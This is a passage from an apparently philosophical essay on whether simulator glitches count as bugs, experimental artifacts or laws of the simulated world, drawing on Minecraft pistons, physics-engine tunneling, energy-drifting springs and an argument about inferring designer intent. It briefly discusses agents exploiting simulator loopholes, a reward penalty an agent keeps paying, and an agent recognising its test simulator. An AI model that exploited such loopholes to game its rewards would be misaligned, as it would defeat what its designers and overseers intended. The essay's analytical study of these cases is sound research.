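*Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, a talk abstract also from WashU, puts more weight on reality than on interests. It argues against constructive empiricism, the view that science needs only theories that fit what we can observe. According to the abstract, this view can't explain why scientists put effort into avoiding artifacts, because they do so to make contact with reality instead of with our own artifice. If that is right, an artifact involves more than a poor fit between predictions and data. This is compatible with the pragmatic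 part of Craver and Dan-Cohen's account, since the scattering of sound waves is as real as the anatomy of the kidney and a researcher still has to choose between them.

### Glitches that became features

If being a bug depends on the designer's intention, a glitch should stop being a bug when the designer decides to keep it. For example, pistons in Minecraft, a game about building with blocks, push other blocks when they receive power. They can also extend when power reaches only the space above them, an effect players call quasi-connectivity. A player reported this as a bug to Mojang, the game's developer. The ticket lists affected versions from 1.4.2 to 1.12 and is marked "Works As Intended". Someone who reported the behaviour again was told on Mojang's tracker that it "is not considered a bug and won't be fixed". A commenter on Mojang's *Piston blockupdate issue* explains that it began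 as a bug and stayed because it was popular and useful.

The piston code may have changed between the listed versions. But closing a ticket doesn't change any code, so an agent that had learned how pistons respond to power would have had nothing to relearn on the day of the decision.

Turner describes this kind of change in software development. A team revises its theory of what its clients want until the theory is stable, then adopts it as the specification. In a phrase Turner borrows from Wittgenstein, the theory has "hardened into a rule". Players' descriptions of pistons changed in the same way. At first they recorded what pistons happened to do, but after the ruling, a new version without quasi-connectivity would have been the faulty one. Players can have practical reasons to want such a ruling. In a 2016 note on another piston ticket at Mojang, someone asked the developers to leave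 a bug alone because so many players' machines depended on it.

Minecraft's Bedrock edition doesn't have quasi-connectivity. On Minecraft Feedback, a player whose friends use consoles complains that basic machines either don't work there or have to be seven times bigger. Another player wants Bedrock left as it is, because the effect would confuse newcomers and break existing machines. Bedrock has a mismatch if the original edition is the target, but the way pistons move in an edition doesn't make that edition the target.

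The two kinds of verdict can disagree, as they do for the fighting game Street Fighter II. Its combos, in which a player follows an ordinary hit with a special move, began as an accident and became a staple of the genre. Game Developer reported that the lead designer, Akira Nishitani, said the team discovered combos as a side effect of making the timing of special moves more forgiving. Capcom Database, a fan wiki, quotes the producer, Noritaka Funamizu, as first noticing them during a bug check. The arcade machine also had another unintended mechanic, the CPS1 chain, which is missing from the version for the SNES home console. Time Extension's *Did You Know SNES Street Fighter II Is Missing A Key Feature* (2023) treats its absence as a gap in the home version. The home version is therefore closer to what the designers originally intended but a less faithful copy of the arcade game.

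In many games, a character can double jump, which means jumping again in mid-air with nothing to push against. No human body can do this, but it isn't a bug, because the designers put it in on purpose. It is a mismatch only if somebody compares the game with real bodies. A sports scientist who used the game to study human jumping would be making that comparison, and if she concluded from the agent's scores that athletes should kick at the top of a jump, her result would be an experimental artifact too. For an agent in the game, the double jump is like box surfing because both let it move without pushing against the ground.

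### One simulator, two purposes

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, complain that reinforcement learning researchers mix up two uses of a simulator. One is to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the best possible Go player. The other is as a proxy for learning in deployment, where an agent has a single environment that nobody can copy or rewind.

The two uses allow different methods. A simulator can run in many copies at once, return to any earlier state, or try several outcomes of the same action. Go-Explore, an algorithm that did very well on difficult Atari games, worked by returning the agent to chosen states. Some researchers called this "cheating". Vandergrift and colleagues reply that it wouldn't be cheating if the stated goal had been to solve Atari games, but its scores would be misleading as evidence about learning in deployment. Another algorithm,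 PQN, can learn from up to 1,024 copies of a simulator. When Vandergrift and colleagues cut it from 128 copies to one on a small Atari-style game, it was much slower. Its published speed depends on those copies, so it doesn't show how fast the algorithm would learn in a factory.

Their argument is about copies and resets rather than faulty physics, but Krakovna and colleagues make the corresponding point about loopholes. It doesn't matter if an agent wins an Atari game through a loophole when researchers are testing whether an algorithm can solve hard tasks, but a loophole does matter when they want a robot to stack Lego blocks. They also discuss a simulated robot that was meant to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They attribute this to "a failure of abstraction", because the task rested on false assumptions about the simulator's physics. A designer can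 fix that by correcting either the physics or her assumptions.

Suppose three teams download the wall task, including the hole. The first runs a competition for the fastest route to the goal, so the hole is part of the course. The second is preparing a robot for a warehouse with brick walls, so the hole is a mismatch. (Vandergrift and colleagues treat this use, in which a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine, as separate from their two cases.) The third is comparing two learning algorithms and doesn't care about warehouses. The hole would mislead them only if one algorithm found it, the other didn't, and they concluded that the first was better at navigation.

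Some glitches are still bugs even when the goal is "solving a simulator." Vandergrift and colleagues give the example of an engineer who looks for the best controller for a simulated wastewater plant to assess the design before building it. Her simulator has a target, the real plant, so a controller that made the water vanish through a numerical error would be no use to her.

### Faults that look objective

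Some faults seem to be faults whatever anybody intended. An overflow gets the arithmetic wrong, a crash stops the program, and an object that passes through a wall does something solid bodies in the real world don't do. Testers can detect many of these faults without a specification, using what Barr and colleagues call implicit oracles. These rely on general knowledge, such as that a program should almost never crash or write past the end of its memory, and they work for nearly all programs. If a general-purpose detector can find bugs in a program whose author is unknown, it's hard to see why an agent would need to know anything about the author to do the same.

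For bugs, the reply is that the detector has a widely shared intention built into it. Barr and colleagues themselves point out that implicit oracles aren't universal, and that a crash may even be the desired result in a system designed to find crashes. A crash is good evidence of a bug because programmers hardly ever want one, which the crash alone doesn't reveal.

Similarly, a counter that overflows to zero gives the wrong answer for ordinary addition but the right one for addition that wraps round, as the hours do on a clock. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general doubt. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* summarises his argument that computational accounts cannot show, without circularity, that a physical system realises one particular function with infinitely many inputs. The paper replies that the standard account of computation can avoid the circularity. But even if the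 counter definitely computes addition with wrap-around, the zero is an error only for someone who needed ordinary addition.

Whether a regularity is a bug depends on somebody's intention, though not always on that of the simulator's designer. Some overflows, for example, break the published rules of a programming language, which are a specification written by a committee rather than by the designer.

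Whether a regularity is an experimental artifact depends on the question the researchers were asking, not on what the simulator's designers intended. The researchers may have downloaded the simulator and have no connection to its designers. If the built-in AI wins battles in a StarCraft experiment, for example, whether those wins spoil the experiment depends on what the researchers were trying to learn.

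The objection is strongest for mismatches between a simulator and its target. Once someone has chosen a target, matched its states to the simulator's and picked a measure, the size of the mismatch is a fact, and the designer can be wrong about it. Even if she wanted the robot to pass through the wall, the simulator would still be wrong about brick. But this mismatch depends on the chosen target, and false physics alone doesn't make a regularity a bug. A video game's double jump breaks the laws of mechanics, and nobody needs to fix it. The evolved radio obeyed every law of electromagnetism but was still an artifact, because its makers had asked for an oscillator.

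## Whether a glitch can be a law of the simulated world

A regularity counts as a bug only by comparison with something outside the simulation, such as a specification or a real warehouse. Nature has no specification, but physicists still don't treat every regularity in it as a law. They must therefore use some other test. If the intended rules of a simulated world passed that test and its glitches failed, an agent could tell them apart without knowing anything about the world's designers.

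Philosophers disagree about the test for a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* lists David Lewis's and David Armstrong's as two influential answers. James Woodward has since proposed an alternative based on what experimenters do.

### Three accounts of laws

Suppose every coin in someone's pocket is silver. That generalization is true, but putting a copper coin in the pocket wouldn't turn it to silver. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, uses a similar example to show that a law has to be more than a true generalization.

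Lewis starts from the complete record of what happens everywhere and at all times. He considers every way of summarizing that record in true sentences and picks the one that best balances simplicity and information. Chen illustrates this with a world of charged particles. A list of the particles and field strengths at every point would be very informative but far too long. "Things exist" is short but conveys almost no information. The equations of electromagnetism take only a few lines, and a great deal follows from them. On Lewis's account, this makes them the laws of that world, and they describe what happens without causing it.

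Simplicity depends on vocabulary, though. Someone could define a word F that applies to all and only the things in the actual world, and sum up the whole record as "everything is F". Lewis rules this out by allowing only terms for natural properties, such as mass and charge.

Armstrong (1983), in *What is a law of nature?*, takes a law to be a relation between universals, not just a regularity. Universals are properties that many things can share. The relation is written N(F, G), where being F necessitates being G. Chen applies this to Newton's second law. Having a given mass and being under a given total force necessitate having an acceleration equal to the force divided by the mass, so any particle with that mass and force has to accelerate at that rate. The relation is contingent, meaning it might not have held.

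Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, examines what happens when someone changes one of the quantities in a generalization. A change to one quantity, X, counts as an intervention if it can affect another quantity, Y, only through X. A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If someone nails the needle at a low reading, no storm follows, so the link between barometer and storm doesn't survive the intervention. The ideal gas law survives many interventions. For example, heating a gas at a fixed volume raises its pressure by the amount the law predicts.

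Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it survives some interventions of this kind, and he allows for degrees of invariance. In an example he borrows from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, the position of a car's accelerator pedal predicts the car's top speed on a flat, dry road. The relation holds when the driver presses the pedal to different depths, but it fails on a hill or after a mechanic cleans the spark plugs. In *Laws*, Woodward (2018) treats laws as generalizations that stay stable under various sorts of changes and don't depend on background conditions.

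### A ball and a thin wall

Fast objects that tunnel through thin walls are a common problem in game development, according to GDQuest's *Tunneling*. For example, a ball small enough to treat as a point moves at speed v straight towards a wall of thickness w = 0.2 m. The engine moves the ball once every Δt = 1/60 of a second and stops it if it's inside the wall at the end of a step.

The ball covers vΔt in one step. Below 12 m/s this is less than 0.2 m, so the ball can't step over the wall. At 30 m/s the ball covers 0.5 m. If the wall spans 10.0 to 10.2 m along the track, a ball that starts at 0.1 m reaches 9.6 m and then 10.1 m, where the engine stops it. A ball that starts at 0.3 m reaches 9.8 m and then 10.3 m, and carries on.

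If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere along a 0.5 m stretch, the ball lands in the wall for 0.2 m of that stretch and misses it for the other 0.3 m. It therefore passes 60% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any speed at which vΔt is greater than w:

P(pass) = 1 − w/(vΔt)

At lower speeds the probability is 0.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance per step (m) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
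| 12 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 24 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 60 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 120 | 2.00 | 90% |

Corona Labs, whose game software uses Box2D, advises developers to make static bodies extra thick if they switch off the engine's protection against tunneling. By the formula, a point-like ball can't pass through a wall that is at least vΔt thick.

Lewis's summary of this world would have to cover every ball's position at every step. It couldn't include "walls stop balls", because that is false here. It could include the engine's own rule, that a ball moves vΔt in each step and stops if it ends a step inside a wall. That rule is short and true, and it covers both the balls that pass and those that stop. Deriving the 60% pass rate also requires an assumption about where the balls start. Chen notes that followers of Lewis can add a probability distribution over initial conditions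 to a deterministic theory, if it adds enough information to the summary. Both "slow balls stop" and "60% of balls at 30 m/s pass" then follow from the same laws, although the designer intended only the first.

On Armstrong's account, the universals might be properties such as being a certain distance from a wall and moving at a certain velocity. The engine runs the same code whenever a ball has those properties, so the ball's next position must follow. Armstrong might not count this as necessitation, since the code isn't part of the simulated world, but the doubt applies equally to simulated gravity. A simulated world suits his account better than the real one in one respect, because the engine's rule connects one actual state to the next. Armstrong wants every universal to belong to something actual, and Chen reports the objection that differential equations break this requirement, since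 a rate of change depends on neighbouring states that never occur.

The formula also does well by Woodward's standard. An experimenter can set the speed of the ball or the thickness of the wall and get the predicted share of passes. If she halves the time step, the share at 30 m/s drops to 20%, as predicted. Repainting the wall makes no difference. The formula fails if she turns on collision checks along the ball's whole path, just as the ideal gas law fails when the molecules are crowded together. By contrast, if every ball that passed on Monday happened to be red, that pattern would be an accident, because painting a ball red wouldn't help it through.

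The accounts can disagree about a glitch that nobody triggers. If no ball ever exceeds 12 m/s, "walls stop balls" is true throughout the world's history, and Lewis's best summary may include it. Woodward would still ask what would happen if someone launched a ball at 30 m/s, and it would pass through the wall 60% of the time. Chen raises a related problem for Lewis. Physicists accept that an empty universe could obey Einstein's equation for gravity, but the simplest summary of that universe would leave gravity out. The simplest summary of a simulated world would likewise leave out an intended rule that never comes into play, such as how a trampoline bounces if nobody steps on it.

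Simulated gravity and tunneling are equally open to the objection that a simulator has no laws at all. Chen describes fundamental laws as principles that nothing deeper explains, and one could object that the program and the computer's electronics explain everything a simulated ball does. At worst, both are like the relation between a car's accelerator pedal and its speed, which holds until someone alters the machinery.

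Some engine limits look even more like laws of physics. According to the Box2D FAQ for the Phaser game framework, a body in the Box2D engine can move no more than 2 metres in a step. At 60 steps a second, this is a universal speed limit of 120 m/s. Unlike the speed of light, it applies only to speeds measured against the engine's own coordinates. A gun on a truck moving at 100 m/s could fire a ball forwards at no more than 20 m/s relative to the truck, but backwards at up to 220 m/s.

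Physicists would find this strange because they expect fundamental laws to be the same for all steadily moving observers. Woodward points out that this expectation comes from discoveries about our world. An agent trained only in Box2D would have no reason to share it.

### A spring that gains energy

Tunneling involves a sudden event, but an engine can also go wrong a little at every step. Take a weight of unit mass on a spring without friction. Its displacement is q and its velocity is p. Its natural frequency is ω, in radians per second. The intended equations are

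dq/dt = p

dp/dt = −ω²q

and they keep the energy, ½(p² + ω²q²), constant. The explicit Euler method advances both quantities from their old values. With primes for the values after one step,

q′ = q + Δt·p

p′ = p − Δt·ω²q

Squaring these and adding them up gives

p′² + ω²q′² = (1 + (ωΔt)²)(p² + ω²q²)

because the two terms in pq cancel. The energy therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step. With ω = 10 and Δt = 1/60, that is an increase of about 2.8%, and the energy doubles in about 25 steps. This takes 0.42 seconds, less than the time of one full swing.

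Measured against the intended equations, the method makes an error that grows without limit. Backward error analysis, a technique for studying numerical methods, starts from the method's output and looks for the equations that the output does satisfy. For this spring there is an exact answer:

dq/dt = 0.991p + 0.822q

dp/dt = −99.1q + 0.822p

The coefficient 0.991 is arctan(ωΔt)/(ωΔt), and 0.822 is ln(1 + (ωΔt)²)/(2Δt). Solving these equations exactly and sampling the solution every 1/60 of a second gives the same numbers as the engine, apart from rounding. The equations describe a slightly slower spring with negative friction, which adds energy to the motion. The engine simulates this spring accurately instead of the one the designer intended. Whether the code or the equation must be corrected depends on what Turner calls the direction of governance.

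For most systems the match is only approximate. In *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, Hairer builds the modified equation by adding corrections in Δt, Δt² and higher powers to the intended equation. Hairer and Lubich note in *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators* that this series usually diverges, so mathematicians have to cut it off. If they choose the cutoff well, the remaining error becomes exponentially small as the time step shrinks. Hairer tests the idea on a particle in a valley with two dips. Explicit Euler sends the particle spiralling outwards, and the modified equation predicts nearly the same spiral.

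With semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity first, a step for the same spring is

p′ = p − Δt·ω²q

q′ = q + Δt·p′

This method doesn't conserve the ordinary energy either, but it does conserve

C = ½(p² + ω²q²) − ½Δt·ω²pq

To check this, put the new values into 2C and replace q′ with q + Δt·p′. The terms in Δt² cancel, which leaves

2C′ = p′(p′ + Δt·ω²q) + ω²q²

By the velocity update, the bracket equals the old p. So 2C′ = p′p + ω²q², and writing out p′ gives p² − Δt·ω²pq + ω²q², which is the old 2C. With the numbers above, the ordinary energy oscillates between 92% and 109% of C without drifting. A physicist in this world who measured carefully would find that C is constant and would probably call it the energy. Hairer reaches the same leading terms by backward error analysis, for springs and other smooth forces.

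The analysis needs smooth equations, so it doesn't cover the ball and the wall. It also gives no information when the time step multiplied by the highest frequency isn't small. Hairer simulates 100 particles that attract and repel one another. At a step of 0.04 the product is about 1, and the energy holds steady, though he can't explain why. At 0.06 the product is 1.5, and the error soon grows too large to fit on the chart. The program still has definite rules for getting from one state to the next, but there is no guarantee that they resemble a slightly altered version of the intended physics.

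The effect also works in reverse, when researchers train a neural network to recover a system's equations from records of its motion. Suppose they film a real frictionless spring 60 times a second and train the network so that an explicit Euler step takes each frame to the next. *Deep Hamiltonian networks based on symplectic integrators* (2020) shows that such training targets an altered equation, which gives the right answers when the method is applied to it. For this spring, the altered equations contain friction, with a coefficient of −0.83, compared with +0.82 in the engine's version. The friction cancels the energy that the method adds, so the network could predict every frame correctly even though its equations include friction that the real spring doesn't have.

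*Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) describes a way to correct a learned equation after training, using backward error analysis for numerical methods that nearly conserve energy. The correction depends on knowing which method the training used, and the researchers know this because they chose it.

### Anomalies and artifacts

An agent that prefers simple models might still identify some glitches without a designer pointing them out. Suppose it has met a thousand solid walls and one it can walk through, like the wall without a collision mesh in the test level built by Bergdahl and colleagues. The shortest description of its experience may be that walls stop bodies, except at that one place. So perhaps the agent can find bugs by looking for exceptions that complicate an otherwise simple model.

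The agent has found an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with its current model. An artifact is a regularity that comes from how the setup was built rather than from what it was meant to present. Scientists have often found anomalies that turned out to be physics. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Some of them searched for an undiscovered planet. In 1915, Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the difference. Real gases also depart from the ideal gas law. The van der Waals equation covers them by allowing for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and Woodward considers it the more invariant of the two laws.

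In 1964, the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a faint hiss from every direction in the sky. They suspected their antenna and cleaned pigeon droppings out of it, but the hiss remained. It was radiation left over from the early universe. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and traced the result to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Both teams examined their equipment to find out whether an unexpected observation was an artifact, which an agent inside a simulator usually can't do.

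Artifacts can also occur without any anomaly. An agent that had only ever handled springs simulated by explicit Euler would expect them to gain energy and would find a spring with constant energy anomalous.

A glitch doesn't always make a theory less elegant, either. For the ball and the wall, an agent that assumed continuous motion would need a long list of exceptions, whereas the stepping rule needs none. The wall without a mesh does add one exception to the rule that walls stop bodies, but so does an intended doorway, and describing the position of either takes the same amount of information.

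Whether a law counts as ugly also depends on who is judging. Chen discusses the worry, which Lewis called "ratbag idealism", that the laws would depend on our minds if our standards decided which summary is best. *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (Dorst, 2018) develops a version of Lewis's account that is meant to explain why creatures like us want to discover laws. If we want to discover them partly because they are useful for prediction, the seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had good reason to include box surfing in their summary.

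An anomaly can still be evidence of an artifact for someone who already knows how programs tend to fail. People who look for signs that our own universe is a simulation rely on this kind of knowledge, which they didn't get from the anomaly.

### Rare, local and random glitches

The wall and spring examples support the claim that a glitch can be a law, because in both the glitch follows from a rule that applies everywhere. The case for calling other glitches laws is weaker.

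Rarity alone doesn't stop a glitch from being a law. A counter may seldom overflow, but addition with wrap-around is a simple rule that covers every sum. The case is weaker when a rare glitch needs a rule of its own. Suppose a learner judges a theory by the number of bits needed to write down the theory and everything it failed to predict. An event with a predicted chance of one in a million takes about 20 bits to record each time it happens. If a special rule for that event takes 100 bits, it saves space only from the sixth occurrence onwards. Before that, the better theory assigns the event a very low probability and leaves it unexplained. Lewis doesn't specify how to weigh simplicity against information, but his account has the same trade-off. His account would also leave out a secret door that the designer had programmed to open once in a million visits.

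Glitches tied to one location are often not laws. Woodward (2017), in *Physical Modality, Laws and Counterfactuals*, stresses the difference between laws and the initial and boundary conditions to which they apply. For the wall without a mesh, the law is that surfaces without a mesh don't stop anything, and the wall's missing mesh is a fact about the layout. If a designer adds the mesh, the wall becomes solid, but the law doesn't change. In his earlier paper, Woodward argues that something can be real and widespread without being a law, as with the radiation that Penzias and Wilson found. This radiation fills the universe at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but its temperature depends on conditions in the early universe.

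A programmer could instead write a line of code that switches off collisions at one set of coordinates, whatever is standing there. Then no general rule about meshes would explain the gap. Philosophers disagree about whether a law can apply to a single place. In an example by Michael Tooley, every fruit in Smith's garden is an apple, and nobody can change this by bringing in other fruit. Chen reports that Tooley seems willing to accept a law about the garden if the pattern is significant enough. Chen himself sees no reason to limit Lewis's account to general facts. Some physicists propose a law about a single moment, that the universe began in a highly ordered state.

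By Woodward's measure, the gap in the code is only slightly invariant. Any body that someone moves to those coordinates will pass through the wall, but if someone moves the wall a metre to the left, the wall will stop every body. A portal that the developers intended at the same spot would be just as fragile.

Randomness doesn't rule out a law if the frequencies are stable. Physicists can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but they have a law for the decay rate. Chen finds Armstrong's treatment of such laws hard to follow, because it isn't clear what a probability of necessitation would be. This difficulty doesn't arise with the ball and the wall, where the chance comes only from the starting point.

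The claim fails for accidents that have no stable frequency. A stray particle from space can flip a bit in the computer's memory and, on a single occasion, put a simulated robot on the far side of a wall. Nothing in the simulated world's earlier states caused this, and repeating the robot's actions won't reproduce the event. It is not a law on any of these accounts, because there is no regularity for a law to describe. The same is true if a designer pauses the program and moves the robot across by hand.

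## The argument that experience alone cannot reveal a bug

A glitch can be as simple and stable as an intended rule, and what makes it a bug is that somebody didn't want it. No agent observes that directly, but scientists work out many things they can't observe, and perhaps an agent could work out its designer's intentions from the way its world behaves. According to the following argument, it can't, however long it trains:

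1. An agent's evidence about its environment is its history, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far.
2. The environment and the agent's policy together fix the probability of every history.
3. Two designers with different intentions can build the same environment.
4. So a regularity can be a bug for one designer and intended by the other, although every history is equally probable in both cases.
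5. So no rule that takes only the history as its input can label the regularity correctly in both cases.

The mathematics behind premise 2 is short. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, writes the probability of a history h under a policy π as a product with two factors for each step:

Pr(h | π, s₀) = π(a₀ | h₀)·P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁)·P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

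The probability of a trajectory includes two factors for each step. One is the policy's probability of choosing the action, given the history so far, and the other is the transition function's probability of the next state. If the agent sees only part of the state, each step also has a factor for the probability of the observation. Rewards add a factor in the same way, but no factor represents what the designer wanted.

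Other formal work also separates what the designer wants from what the agent experiences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses one function for the designer's real preferences, another for the approximate reward the agent gets, and a third for the environment, which gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines a designer's goals over the designer's own observations, which may include more than the agent's. A designer may be dismayed by a video of her robot vanishing into a wall, but her reaction isn't part of the agent's history.

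The last step follows because a rule gives the same answer whenever it gets the same history. If it answers "bug", it is wrong if the designer intended the regularity. Guessing doesn't help, because a rule that answers "bug" with probability q is wrong with probability q when the regularity was intended and 1 − q when it wasn't. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

### One wall, two designers

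Suppose Anna and Ben each build a game level with a wall between the start and the goal. Anna means the wall to be solid but forgets to give it a collision mesh. Ben leaves the mesh off on purpose because he wants a secret door, so the two files are identical.

The route through the wall takes 3 steps, one up to the wall, one through it, and one on to the goal. The route around the wall takes 10. The agent gets a reward of 1 on the last step and nothing before that. With a discount of 0.9, the reward loses a tenth of its value for each earlier step. The route through the wall is therefore worth 0.9² = 0.81, and the route around it is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. These values are the same in both levels, so the best policy in both is to go through the wall.

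An agent that uses Q-learning approaches these values gradually. The table shows its estimates for the three steps of the short route if every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent has tried only this route.

| Trips completed | Up to the wall | Through the wall | On to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

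On the second trip, for example, the estimate for going through the wall moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 0.5, which gives 0.225. If the two training runs use the same random choices, the agents end up with identical numbers. With different random choices, the numbers would differ, but no more than they would between two runs in Anna's level. The same holds for an agent that learns to predict the next state.

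A more sophisticated agent could keep explicit beliefs about the designer and update them by Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × Pr(h | Anna's level) / Pr(h | Ben's level)

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that Anna built the level. It chooses its actions the same way regardless of who built the level, and the two levels respond in the same way, so every factor in the numerator cancels with one in the denominator. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million trips through the wall.

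The same agent can learn quickly about the wall itself. If it is also unsure whether the gap lets it through always or only half the time, ten passes in a row multiply the odds in favour of "always" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Kripke raised the same problem about which function a machine computes, as Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism*. Kripke defined an operation, "quus", which gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A machine that answers 5 for 68 and 57 has malfunctioned if it is an adding machine but worked properly if it is a quadding machine, and even the behaviour caused by a stuck gear is correct under some odd enough program.

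Some commenters on Feser's post objected that anyone who understood the circuits could tell which kind of machine it was. Inspecting the circuits would show what the machine will do with numbers nobody has tried. Similarly, an agent that could read the code of Anna's level would learn that the wall has no mesh, but it would find the same code in Ben's. Feser points out that we could ask the programmer, but then the answer comes from outside the machine. Kripke used the argument against the theory that the mind is a computer program, a much more controversial conclusion than the point about intentions needed here.

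Anna and Ben are invented, but people do sometimes have two different intentions for the same code. For example, when Mojang ruled that the odd behavior of Minecraft's pistons was intended, the ruling itself changed nothing in the game.

### Knowledge from earlier training

Premise 1 is doubtful for any agent that has learned something before it enters the level. A human tester who walks through a wall usually reports a bug at once, because she has seen other games and knows walls are meant to stop people. Language models trained on large amounts of text and code have a similar background.

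*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can find bugs that nobody has reported. The researchers took 200 open-source web applications, each with a real bug, and gave the agents the code, a running copy and a request that named only an area of the product. In one application, the project-management tool Focalboard, a board that one user shared with another never appeared in the recipient's sidebar. All four agents that the researchers examined closely reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. Claude Opus 5 concluded that it was intended, because the project's existing tests expected no change to the sidebar. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other problems without comment.

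The empty sidebar alone can't explain these verdicts, because it was the same for all four agents. The agents differed in their training, and Opus 5 relied on a piece of evidence in the files. The results also show that an agent with the right background can often recognise a bug without a bug report. Averaged over 14 agents, 75% of attempts reached the faulty feature and 50% identified the faulty behaviour. Yao and colleagues had chosen bugs that any user would agree needed fixing, so general knowledge of what users want helped a lot. When they told five of the agents what the bug was and what should have happened, pass rates rose from 35–52% to about 96%.

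We can repair the premise by counting everything the agent has ever learned as part of its history. An agent with a given background would still have the same evidence in Anna's level as in Ben's, so it still couldn't be right about both. But this limitation is now much less serious, because if nine out of ten missing meshes are mistakes, an agent that always answers "bug" will be right nine times out of ten. It would have learned that proportion from other programs and the people who complained about them, since it couldn't learn it by walking through this wall.

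The agents that Bergdahl and colleagues used for game testing had no such background when training began. For them the original premise is accurate.

### A penalty for using the gap

The designer sets the rewards, which are part of the history, so perhaps she can use them to mark a bug. Suppose Anna notices the gap but can't repair it, so she subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the agent goes through it. The short route is now worth −0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09, and the agent learns to go around.

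The penalty has changed the agent's behaviour, but Ben could have designed his secret door with the same penalty for using it. The agent's histories in the two levels would again match, and in both it would learn that going through the gap brings a penalty, which is all it needs to know to choose a route.

If Anna subtracts a smaller penalty of 0.3, the short route is worth 0.81 − 0.27 = 0.54, which is still more than 0.39. So the agent keeps going through the wall and takes the penalty each time. Anna may regard this as repeated cheating, but Ben would expect it of a traveller in a hurry.

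### Clues in the design

A better objection to the argument is that two designers with different intentions can build the same level without being equally likely to do so. Designers who want secret doors often draw a faint outline on the wall, whereas a designer who forgets a mesh has no reason to.

Suppose that of 1,000 designers, 990 want a solid wall and 10 want a secret door. About 1% of those who want a solid wall forget the mesh, so there are roughly 10 accidental gaps and 10 deliberate ones. An agent that knows these figures and finds a gap should consider it equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. Suppose also that 8 of the 10 deliberate gaps have an outline and, by coincidence, so does 1 of the 10 accidental ones. The odds are then 8 to 1 that a gap with an outline is deliberate, and 9 to 2 that a gap without one is accidental.

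So the agent can learn something about the designer from the level. The odds between Anna and Ben stayed at 9 to 1 only because the example assumed that both had built this same level, whether or not it had an outline. In general, the intention affects the environment and the environment affects the history, so the history is evidence about the intention only through what it reveals about the environment. Once the agent knows exactly how its level looks and behaves, more experience of the level adds no evidence about the intention. To infer the intention, the agent also needs to know how often designers with each intention build such a level, and it can't learn that from one level.

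*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot that reasons in this way about rewards. A designer, Alice, writes a reward function for crossing terrain that doesn't deal properly with lava. The robot treats the function as evidence of what she wanted, not as a definition, so it can consider that she might have wanted to penalise lava. A similar robot in Anna's level might suspect that Anna left out a penalty for walking through walls because she thought it was impossible. The robot in the paper can reason about Alice because the researchers, not its experience of crossing terrain, supplied the assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment.

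Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because a level depends on the designer's skill as well as her intentions. A passable wall could be the work of a careful designer who wanted a door or a careless one who wanted a wall. Researchers face the same difficulty when they infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a proof that nobody can uniquely divide a policy into a reward function and a method of planning. Even a preference for simple explanations doesn't always pick out the right division. Researchers have to add assumptions about what the agent ought to do, which they can't get from observation alone.

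More varied evidence would help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that observers can remove part of the ambiguity about an agent's reward function by watching the agent in several well-chosen environments. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for intention that also involves changing the agent's circumstances. In the video game CoinRun, an agent travels to the end of the level and collects a coin. To test whether the agent intends to get the coin, the experimenter guarantees it the coin in advance. If the agent still travels to the end, getting the coin was not its reason for going there.

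We could test Anna and Ben in the same way by telling each of them about the gap. Anna would add the mesh, and Ben would leave the level alone. An agent inside a finished level can't run this test, because the level stays the same even if its designer would have wanted to change it. If Anna did patch the wall during training, her agent's history would begin to differ from that of Ben's agent.

### Files that reveal the designer's purpose

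Sometimes the agent can read what the designer wanted. Suppose Anna left the comment "collision mesh still missing" in her code, where the agent can read it, and Ben's file has no such comment. Files an agent can read are part of its environment, so the two environments differ and the argument no longer applies to them.

This is a realistic possibility for agents that work with code. In the early experiments for *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), one agent recognised the simulator from its sensor names and reporting conventions. Yao and colleagues withheld from their agents the original bug report, the correct repair and the project's history, and blocked internet access, because any of these could have revealed the answer.

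Written evidence can still mislead. The tests that Opus 5 trusted in Focalboard recorded what someone had expected the program to do, and that expectation matched the buggy behavior. Ben could also copy Anna's comment into his own file as a hint for players who like to read code. He is unlikely to, so an agent that knows how programmers behave should take the comment as strong evidence of a mistake. But an agent that has never learned what comments are for could not draw that conclusion from it.

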